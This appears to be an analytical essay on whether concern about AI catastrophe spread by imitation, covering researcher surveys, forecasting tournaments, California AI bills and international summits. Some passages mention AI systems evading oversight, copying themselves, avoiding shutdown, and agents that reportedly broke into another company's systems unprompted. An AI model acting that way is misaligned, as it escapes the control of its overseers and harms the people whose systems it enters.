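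The values of r here are assumptions. Nobody has measured the correlation for opinions about extinction, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since measuring people's errors requires knowing the right answer. The formula also overstates the evidence that open letters provide, because it assumes every signature is an honest estimate of the risk, which Vardi's and Schneier's were not, and ignores everyone who declined to sign. Three hundred signatures are much stronger evidence if the organizers approached 400 people than if they approached 4,000.

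Correlated errors can come from copying or from shared evidence, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. Suppose 300 people want to know the temperature of a room. If they all read the same thermometer, their misreadings largely cancel out, and their average is badly wrong only if the thermometer is faulty. If one person reads it and the other 299 repeat the number, the average can also be wrong because that person misread it. A few of the 299 could catch the misreading by checking the thermometer themselves, but it would take a second thermometer to expose a fault in the first.

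Hinton was reacting to PaLM and Bengio mainly to ChatGPT and GPT-4. These models were much alike, so the two men's reactions were not fully independent evidence. If fluent language makes a machine seem closer to general intelligence than it is, it would have led both of them to overestimate the models, however carefully each had thought. Each new generation of models has since given them further evidence. People who signed because Hinton had signed were relying on his judgement as well as on the models.

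## Researchers' risk estimates before and after the 2023 statements

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had been asking AI researchers since 2016 how likely an AI catastrophe is. The organizers of the two 2023 appeals did not ask anyone for such an estimate. AI Impacts happened to run one survey in summer 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and another in autumn 2023, after the appeals. If the events of spring 2023 raised researchers' risk estimates, either because researchers imitated each other or because of what GPT-4 could do, the estimates should be higher in the second survey.

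### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace led the surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, from 2016. She and her colleagues wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. They told respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which they called "high-level machine intelligence", will exist at some point. Respondents then divided a probability of 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

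AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated this question and added two more direct ones for random subsets of respondents. One was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The other was about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 answers to the same questions and to a new version with a 100-year deadline.

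| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors invited | NeurIPS and ICML | NeurIPS and ICML, about 4,271 people | Six venues, 18,459 working addresses |
| Responses | 259 to the main question about dates | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | Somewhat higher than in 2023 | 17% | 15% |
| Extremely bad outcome: median, mean | 5%, 9% | 5%, 14% | 5%, 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances: median, mean | Not asked | 5%, 15.7% (149 answers) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321 answers) |
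| The same from failure to control AI: median, mean | Not asked | 10%, 20.5% (162 answers) | 10%, 19.4% (661 answers) |
| From AI advances within 100 years: median, mean | Not asked | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655 answers) |

The mean rose by half a point on the question about AI advances and fell by about one point on the question about control. Few people answered these questions in 2022, and the answers varied widely, so chance could hide a real change. The 95 percent range for the change in the mean runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 4 on the first question, and from a fall of 6 to a rise of 3 on the second. A small increase is possible, but anything close to a doubling is very unlikely.

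Answers to the five-way question changed more, with the mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes falling from 14 to 9 percent and the share of respondents who gave them at least a 10 percent chance falling from 48 to 38 percent. The 2022 sample, surveyed in the summer before ChatGPT's release, was the most worried of the three on this question. Most of the rise in support for safety research also came before the public alarm. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, and then only to 70 percent in 2023.

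Estimates of this size predate the surveys. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups nearly the same five-way question in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence gave "existential catastrophe" a mean probability of 24 percent. Among the 100 most-cited authors in AI, the mean was 8 percent, though only 29 replied. Müller and Bostrom also describe a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI pioneer Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual machine "takeover". About half of those who answered thought the risk was negligible, and most of the others thought it was substantial.

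### What a constant median can hide

The explanation that people had withheld their opinions is the only one of the three in which risk estimates stay the same, so it best fits AI researchers as a whole. In 2022, months before the subject reached a wide audience, nearly half of them already put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 percent or more.

The median estimate was already 5 percent before spring 2023, so it would probably stay there even if all the changes that began that spring were reversed. If imitation had raised the median from 1 percent to 5 in 2023, it might return to 1 once the imitation stopped.

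The surveys say much less about the people who signed. Suppose that 300 of the roughly 20,000 researchers on the 2023 mailing list had signed one of the appeals, and that each of them had raised their estimate by 30 points. The mean for the whole group would have gone up by less than half a point, which is too little for these surveys to detect. Hinton's and Bengio's changes of mind are therefore compatible with a flat average. (Bengio took part in the 2023 survey, as did Dan Hendrycks, who organized the one-sentence statement.)

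Larger shifts could also have gone unnoticed, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 40 say 1 percent, 25 say 5 percent and 35 say 20 percent. If 14 of those who said 1 percent switch to 20 percent, the median is still 5 percent. The gap between the 25th and the 75th person stays at 19 points, which is also the gap that Grace and colleagues report for both years. The mean rises by 2.7 points, but that could easily go undetected in a comparison with 149 people in 2022.

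The two samples also contained mostly different people. The team expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, although researchers who had published in the original two answered much like everyone else where the team checked. A better test would compare each person's answers to the same question at two dates. In 2022 AI Impacts recontacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a related one from 2019, but that comparison ends before ChatGPT's release. Nobody surveyed this population in June 2023, so estimates could have jumped in May and fallen back by October.

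### Earlier dates but the same risk

Researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive changed while their risk estimates stayed flat, so the flat estimates can't be explained by researchers giving the same numbers every time. The combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in October 2023. It moved one year in the six years between the first two surveys, then 13 years in the next fourteen months or so.

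These dates depend on the wording. In 2023, half the respondents gave the number of years until a 50 percent chance, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed future years, which implied 34 years. That 17-year gap is wider than the 13-year shift between the surveys. But the team gave the two wordings equal weight in both years, and even the longer 2023 figure is below the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the combined date also depends on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and merge the curves. The 2047 date is therefore uncertain, but the team used the same method for both years, so the shift is more reliable than either date.

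ChatGPT and GPT-4 are the obvious explanation, and researchers could have reacted to them independently. But part of the 13-year shift may have been a general change of mood, which leaves some room for imitation. The team also asked about 32 specific tasks, such as writing a bestselling novel or folding laundry, and the expected dates for these moved by only one year on average, with eleven moving later. Distant dates have more room to move than near ones, but the forecasts for concrete tasks should have shifted more if researchers had been updating only on what the new models could do.

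Respondents' forecast for the arrival of advanced AI moved from 2060 to 2047, but their risk estimates did not follow. The extinction questions asked in both years have no deadline, so someone who thinks the danger will come sooner can give the same answer as before. A version with a 100-year deadline was added in 2023, but an arrival 13 years earlier would hardly affect answers to that one either. Respondents as a group apparently did not think that having less time to prepare made catastrophe much more likely.

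People worry more about a danger when they expect it sooner, as Bengio did, even if it is no more probable. Stated concern can therefore rise for a good reason while risk estimates stay the same. Concern could also fall without a change in those estimates, if AI progress slowed and researchers came to expect the danger later.

### Objections to the questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to those could support an alarming headline.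 Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

Dietterich is right about the five-way question, but the direct questions about extinction do not include that assumption. Their means in 2023 were also higher, at 14 to 19 percent against 9 percent for the five-way question, when we would expect them to be lower if the assumption had inflated the answers. Having to divide 100 percent among five outcomes may have reminded people of the other four. A change of wording shifted the answers by several points within a single survey, far more than the half-point change between years on the question about AI advances. The narrower question about losing control even had a higher median than the broader one that includes it. One person could not consistently give both answers, but different people answered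 the two questions.

The economist Ezra Karger and his co-authors found a much larger framing effect, in work that Grace and colleagues cite as a warning about their own. Karger's team showed some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, then asked them for odds in the form "1 in X". They put the risk of extinction from AI nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those who answered in the ordinary way.

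Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. She added that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, although they had presumably come across other rare events by then. This is a fair answer to the claim that 5 percent is a rounding error. It is a weaker answer to the possibility that people say 5 percent when they mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". If so, the number could stay the same for years while people's worry changed a good deal.

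Critics also doubted that the respondents were typical. Margaret Mitchell, who had also criticized the pause letter, suspected that busy senior people were missing. The survey team's check partly supports her: researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average, and those in industry were 61 percent as likely. In its journal version, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups responded at similar rates, which seems to understate these differences.

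The greater worry is that people who fear AI were more willing to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5 percent on a version of the extinction question before the event started. Grace's team took more care to avoid this bias, describing the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and paying respondents $50. About 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end. Some people still left after looking at the first pages, as someone with Dietterich's objections might. Grace's best evidence against such bias is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 percent, so enthusiasts for the subject did not produce that figure.

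Some organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that regards AI as a major threat to humanity, helped fund AI Impacts. AI Impacts says much of the money went to respondents, to reduce bias. Readers who find that unconvincing have reason to distrust the 5 percent figure, but less reason to distrust the comparison between years. Dietterich himself complained that the questions were slanted "as in previous years", and a constant slant cannot create or hide much of a trend.

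### Forecasters paid to persuade one another

A tournament tested more directly whether people adopt one another's estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, where Karger is research director, brought together 169 people from June to October 2022. About half were experts on AI or other threats to humanity, and the others were *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed and revised them in teams. The organizers offered money for persuasive explanations. Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, they also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say.

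The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, according to the Institute and its co-author Rose Hadshar. Extinction here included a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The experts' median was 12 percent, and the superforecasters' 2.13 percent, for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

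This is evidence against the idea that risk estimates spread easily from person to person. It also fits poorly with models of how sensible people learn from each other, in which groups end up agreeing when members can see one another's probabilities and reasons. The participants could see both, but they hardly learned from each other.

The tournament's conditions may have made participants more stubborn. Several of them commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One remembered waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people less willing to change their minds. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters, so many in each group may have arrived with settled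 views. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out, so participants could not take it into account.

### A debate during the spring of 2023

The Institute ran its next study in April and May 2023, while the pause letter was in the news and Hinton was leaving Google. The 22 participants already disagreed strongly. The 11 concerned participants were experts whom effective altruists had recommended, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Both groups read, wrote and talked for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

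The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports two groups' estimates of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Over eight weeks of debate, the concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, though many participants said the study's arguments were not what changed their estimates. In the worked example of a cascade, one private impression doubles or halves the odds. Each group's median odds changed by less than that, and the sceptics' odds would still have to double nearly eight times to match the concerned group's.

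The same people took part at the start and the end, so the study offers rare evidence of how individuals' views changed that spring. The concerned group became slightly less worried while public alarm was growing, and the sceptics barely changed their views. With only 11 people in each group, the exact sizes of the changes mean little. The organizers had also picked people with firm opinions, whereas a cascade would mostly draw in people without them.

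Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the stalemate. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of debate would have produced agreement. Much of the dispute was about timing. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being over the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. But the median concerned participant gave 2045 as the year when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic gave 2450.

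The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics put the chance of this finding at about 1 percent and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 to 1 percent. Yet learning the answer to even the best question would, on average, close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

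Both groups also found it informative whether their own peers would change their minds about the risk. A well-informed colleague's change of mind is a sign that new evidence exists, so being swayed by it need not be imitation. But the result suggests that opinion on AI risk is more sensitive to peers changing their minds than to criticism from the other side. A researcher who has discounted LeCun's objections for years might take the same objections more seriously if they came from Bengio.

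## 2024: the veto of California's SB 1047

The best-known American attempt to legislate in response to the warnings of 2023 was California's SB 1047, which Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes. Its sponsors included the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organized the one-sentence statement on extinction the year before. Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. By the new year, several commentators thought that concern about AI catastrophe had been defeated along with the bill.

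### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered versions that another developer had trained further at a cost of more than $10 million. The bill dealt only with "critical harms", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Comparably serious harms counted too, but not harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

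Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and publish a plan for testing and managing its dangers. The bill also required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause critical harm, and to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2026. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and could not punish employees who reported dangers to the state.

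The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for a repeat. Courts could also have awarded damages and issued injunctions. A developer's main duty would have been to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases, so a catastrophe would not by itself have made the developer liable.

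The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The largest concessions came in August. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that Wiener gave up a proposed new regulator, the penalty of perjury for false certifications, and fines for violations that neither caused harm nor threatened it imminently. "Reasonable care" also replaced "reasonable assurance", which had sounded more like a guarantee. Other changes made the bill stricter. In June the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had proposed requiring outside audits from 2028, but the final text required them from 2026.

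The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day. The August changes had mostly made the bill milder, so the increased opposition in the Senate probably had more to do with the summer's lobbying than with the text.

### Supporters and opponents

The bill's most prominent scientific supporters had also spoken out in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in a letter of 7 August 2024 (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They noted that it required no licence and relied on companies' own assessments of risk, and they thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years rather than decades. Bengio (2024) added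 in an op-ed that the bill would encourage research on AI safety.

Elon Musk also supported the bill, as did at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's company xAI. Scott Aaronson, who had not signed the pause letter, supported it too.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic's work with specialists in biological and computer security suggested that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time. But he still worried that the state could use audits and court orders to interfere before any harm had occurred.

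OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day, 21 August. OpenAI (2024) argued that weapons and national security were matters for the federal government, and that the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It supported the goal of developing frontier models safely. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement 15 months earlier, and the company did not withdraw that concern in its letter. Either Altman's concern was never very deep, or he feared the technology but still opposed this particular law, which would bind his own company.

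Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, according to Reuters' report in ThePrint. Meta's Yann LeCun feared that developers might stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, if they could be liable for what others did with them. Andrew Ng preferred rules against specific abuses such as deepfake pornography. The Stanford computer scientist Li (2024) argued in an op-ed that the well-intended bill would harm the American AI ecosystem. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, told KQED that the bill was "as well-intentioned as it is ill-informed".

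Most of these objections concern the remedy. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two members of Congress from California, came closer to disputing the danger. They wrote that standards and tests for AI safety were too immature to support such a law, and that the bill focused on "speculative misuse" instead of the scams and sexual images that already hurt people. They thought controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons would be more effective. They also cited *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper which argues that apparent sudden jumps in a model's abilities can result from the way researchers score them. That argument is relevant to how predictable AI progress is, but it doesn't limit how capable models can become. The paper had also been public for more than a year.

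So the famous scientists took the same sides in 2024 as in 2023. If Hinton or Bengio had been having second thoughts, a fight over an actual bill that would have burdened their colleagues and former students would have been a natural time to show them.

### What the veto message said about the danger

Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's design. Because it covered only the most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models became equally or more dangerous. He said it imposed strict standards on even the most basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's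 50 leading AI companies.

Newsom's point about small models has some force. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computing threshold but not its $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less would have remained outside the law. His point about high-risk settings applies less well to this bill. It makes sense for a system that helps doctors choose treatments, but a person who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot. His description of the bill's standards as stringent is also debatable. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly told companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it.

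Newsom agreed with Wiener about the danger. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. His remark about small models even implies that the danger extends beyond the models the bill covered. His wording suggests slight doubt, since he praised measures against "specific, known risks" and "demonstrable risks", and nobody had demonstrated an AI catastrophe. But that was already well known, and he cited no new evidence, such as a test, incident or forecast, that a catastrophe was less likely than people had thought.

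Newsom's veto is also weak evidence that he privately knew something reassuring, because he would have faced the same companies and members of Congress whether the danger was small or large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that he had an 80 percent chance of vetoing the bill if the danger was small and a 70 percent chance if it was large. The veto would then multiply the odds that the danger was large by seven-eighths. In the earlier example of people deciding whether to sign a statement, the public odds would fall from 4 to 1 to 3.5 to 1, or from 80 percent to 78, and the next person would still sign whatever their own impression was. To count for as much as one private impression, the veto would have to be twice as likely if the danger was small as if it was large.

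The veto was much more informative about politics. Legislators learned that large majorities were not enough, and companies learned that a governor who said he shared a bill's aims could still be persuaded to stop it. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of "massive corporations". The legislature did not override the veto.

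### Announcements of defeat

Even before the veto, some commentators said that "doomers", a nickname for people who warn of AI catastrophe, had lost. Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* in May 2024, the week Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI. It argued that Sutskever had been the last influential leader there to question Altman's push to release products fast, and that people who considered it a crime to slow AI down now controlled much of the industry's money. It added that Altman could still sound like a doomer, but "he acts like an accelerationist". This was a plausible account of how AI companies were behaving, but a poor guide to what legislators were doing, since the California Senate passed SB 1047 almost unanimously that same month.

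On 1 January 2025 TechCrunch wrote that the tech industry's "practical and prosperous vision" of AI, which also benefited the industry financially, had drowned out the warnings. OODA Loop's *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024* reproduces the passage. In Techdirt's *2024*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt instead blamed the campaigners. She argued that they had frightened people into supporting extreme and vaguely written rules, which academics and startups then united to oppose.

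Commercial interest is the easiest to accept of the causes these writers name, but it has the least bearing on how risky AI is. Companies also had a financial interest in AI in 2023, but by 2024 they had products to sell and a bill to oppose. Their influence can explain why warnings got less attention and why the bill failed, even if nobody concluded that the warnings were wrong.

The charge of overreach is more interesting because Amodei, who supported the bill, partly agreed with it. He wrote that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because, until very late, its proponents "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens. Weiss-Blatt's examples go well beyond that bill. They include a proposal for a 20-year pause and a Center for AI Safety proposal to ban open-source models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold in SB 1047. Meta's Llama 2 exceeded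 that limit, and she thinks wanting to ban such models looks ridiculous in hindsight.

This is a reasonable criticism of the proposals, and anyone who had taken the campaigners' alarm on trust had reason to trust them less. It is weaker evidence about the risk itself. If someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent over the next 50 years, spread evenly, two years without one should lower that estimate to 9.6 percent. Only people who had expected disaster almost immediately should have changed their minds much.

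The third cause, disappointing models, would be real evidence for worrying less. Axios wrote that doomsday scenarios looked more far-fetched as the public got used to "the limits and frustrations" of AI tools, and TechCrunch made a similar point about illogical answers, judging by a rewritten copy of its article on All Global News. Hinton and Bengio had become alarmed because models improved faster than they expected, so a lasting slowdown should have reassured them. In May 2024 there was a case that such a slowdown had begun. GPT-4 was 14 months old, no rival was clearly much better, and chatbots still made absurd mistakes. A researcher who had expected another leap within the year like the one from ChatGPT to GPT-4 could reasonably have pushed back their forecast.

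But mistakes in consumer products are weak evidence about what the next systems will do, and people with better information said progress was still fast. Anthropic wrote in its letter that capabilities were advancing "extremely quickly". Newsom had good reason to cite a slowdown in arguing against the bill, but he wrote that they were still growing "at an impressive pace". Seventeen days before the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers and was much better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming. If learning the models' limits had been making people less afraid, the staff of AI companies should have been among the first to relax, yet more than a hundred current and former employees had just asked Newsom to sign the bill. (They were self-selected from a workforce of many thousands, so they may not have been typical.) Stronger evidence against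 a slowdown came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems on their own, which was far beyond anything the chatbots of 2024 could do.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted AI experts to help California develop safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). They included Li, who had opposed the bill, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In July 2025 Wiener built the group's recommendations into a new bill, SB 53 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

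SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure rules but dropped most of the rules about what companies must do beyond disclosure. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the loss of safety and liability provisions to industry lobbying. Three months later, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had also reduced the number of employees who qualify for whistleblower protection.

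California has since added to the law. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register from 2029. On 18 September he also ordered state agencies to recommend whether to require independent checks and "kill switches", according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The bill he vetoed would have required both audits and a shutdown capability.

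| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | California law in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Required, for a narrower set of incidents |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Fewer people qualify |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Voluntary |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required; recommendations ordered |
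| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Public computing cluster for researchers | Planned | Planned |

SB 53's narrower reporting rule did not cover the OpenAI agents' hack, and Wiener now calls the narrowing a mistake, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. SB 1047 would arguably have covered it. Its definition of a safety incident included a model doing things no user had asked for, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and its duties began before a model's release. In their letter, Bengio and his co-authors had predicted that the mistake of giving up the bill's basic measures would become more evident within a year, but this example came almost two years after the letter.

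New York followed California on 19 December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but only on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53. The act requires developers of the largest models to be open about their safety measures and to report incidents. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as common to all three laws.

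SB 53 and the RAISE Act both remained law in autumn 2026. California was still working out how to apply SB 53, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to influence AI governance well beyond its borders. The main threat to the two laws came from the federal government, whose Justice Department had set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes growing tension between state and federal governments.

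### Collapse or delay?

The veto delayed the disclosure rules by one year. It has delayed the audit and shutdown rules by at least two, and there is a fair chance that California will eventually adopt some version of them. The veto looks more like a defeat for the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and the fines tied to training costs, since California has not revived either.

This is hard to reconcile with a collapse of concern among legislators, who could have dropped the subject after the veto. But it does not show that their concern was strong, because SB 53 required little of the big developers that they had not already voluntarily promised to do. A legislator could vote for it without being very worried.

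New York deliberately moved its law towards California's text, so the three state laws are not independent judgements about the danger. But the states had a practical reason to copy one another, because companies complain less when state rules match. Each new state that adopts the same rules also makes it more awkward for the others to drop them, so copying makes the policy harder to reverse even if the legislators have learned nothing from each other about AI.

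## February 2025: the Paris summit and the change in official language

Less than five months after the veto of SB 1047, governments met in Paris for the third summit in the AI series that began at Bletchley Park. Most of the countries that had warned of catastrophe at Bletchley signed the Paris joint statement, which did not mention catastrophic risk. The issue had clearly become less prominent in policy, and some observers concluded that the concern itself was obsolete.

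### What the governments signed

The governments at Bletchley had warned in November 2023 of "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) also mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do things nobody wanted. The governments promised only to study the risks together, develop policies suited to their own countries and meet again in 2024.

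Governments met in Seoul in May 2024 and produced two main texts, both published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the EU described safety, innovation and inclusivity as "interrelated goals" and did not mention catastrophe. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific about the danger than the Bletchley signatories had been. They named "severe risks" from models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or that could "evade human oversight" by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also hoped to propose thresholds for unacceptable risk before the Paris summit. China, which had signed at Bletchley, signed neither text.

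The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, has one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it, the signatories commend the two earlier summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". They do not mention weapons, loss of control or the thresholds. Most of their promises concern other subjects, such as a platform for AI in the public interest and an observatory for AI's energy use.

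New Delhi hosted a fourth summit in February 2026. The United States, Britain, China and Russia signed its declaration, according to ThePrint. The declaration calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust and economic benefits, but Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contains no concrete commitments. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the meeting as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

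| Summit | Who signed | On the gravest risks | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, Britain and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Joint research on the risks, and national policies to match |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU; not China | Ministers only: "severe risks", including models that "evade human oversight" | Proposals for risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
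| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or Britain | Nothing | A public-interest AI platform; observatories for energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organizations at first, including the US, Britain and China | A general call for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Voluntary initiatives |

Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, 22 also signed in Paris. Much like Tara in the worked example of a cascade, who signs regardless of her own impression, these governments signed both a text that warns of catastrophe and one that leaves it out. We can therefore learn little from either signature about what their ministers believed. The Bletchley signatures were never good evidence that 28 governments were worried, and the Paris statement is poor evidence that they had stopped worrying.

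### Science fiction and side events

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for AI, told the opening ceremony that it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of AI's uses, as China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) reports. Banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction", according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary by Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

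The summit organizers left the International AI Safety Report, which the Bletchley summit had asked for, to a side event. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes this as putting it "into a back room". Yoshua Bengio had led the report with about 100 other experts, and it had come out shortly before the summit. According to Peter Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, its 298 pages covered AI's possible use in hacking and biological attacks, as well as systems that might permanently escape human control.

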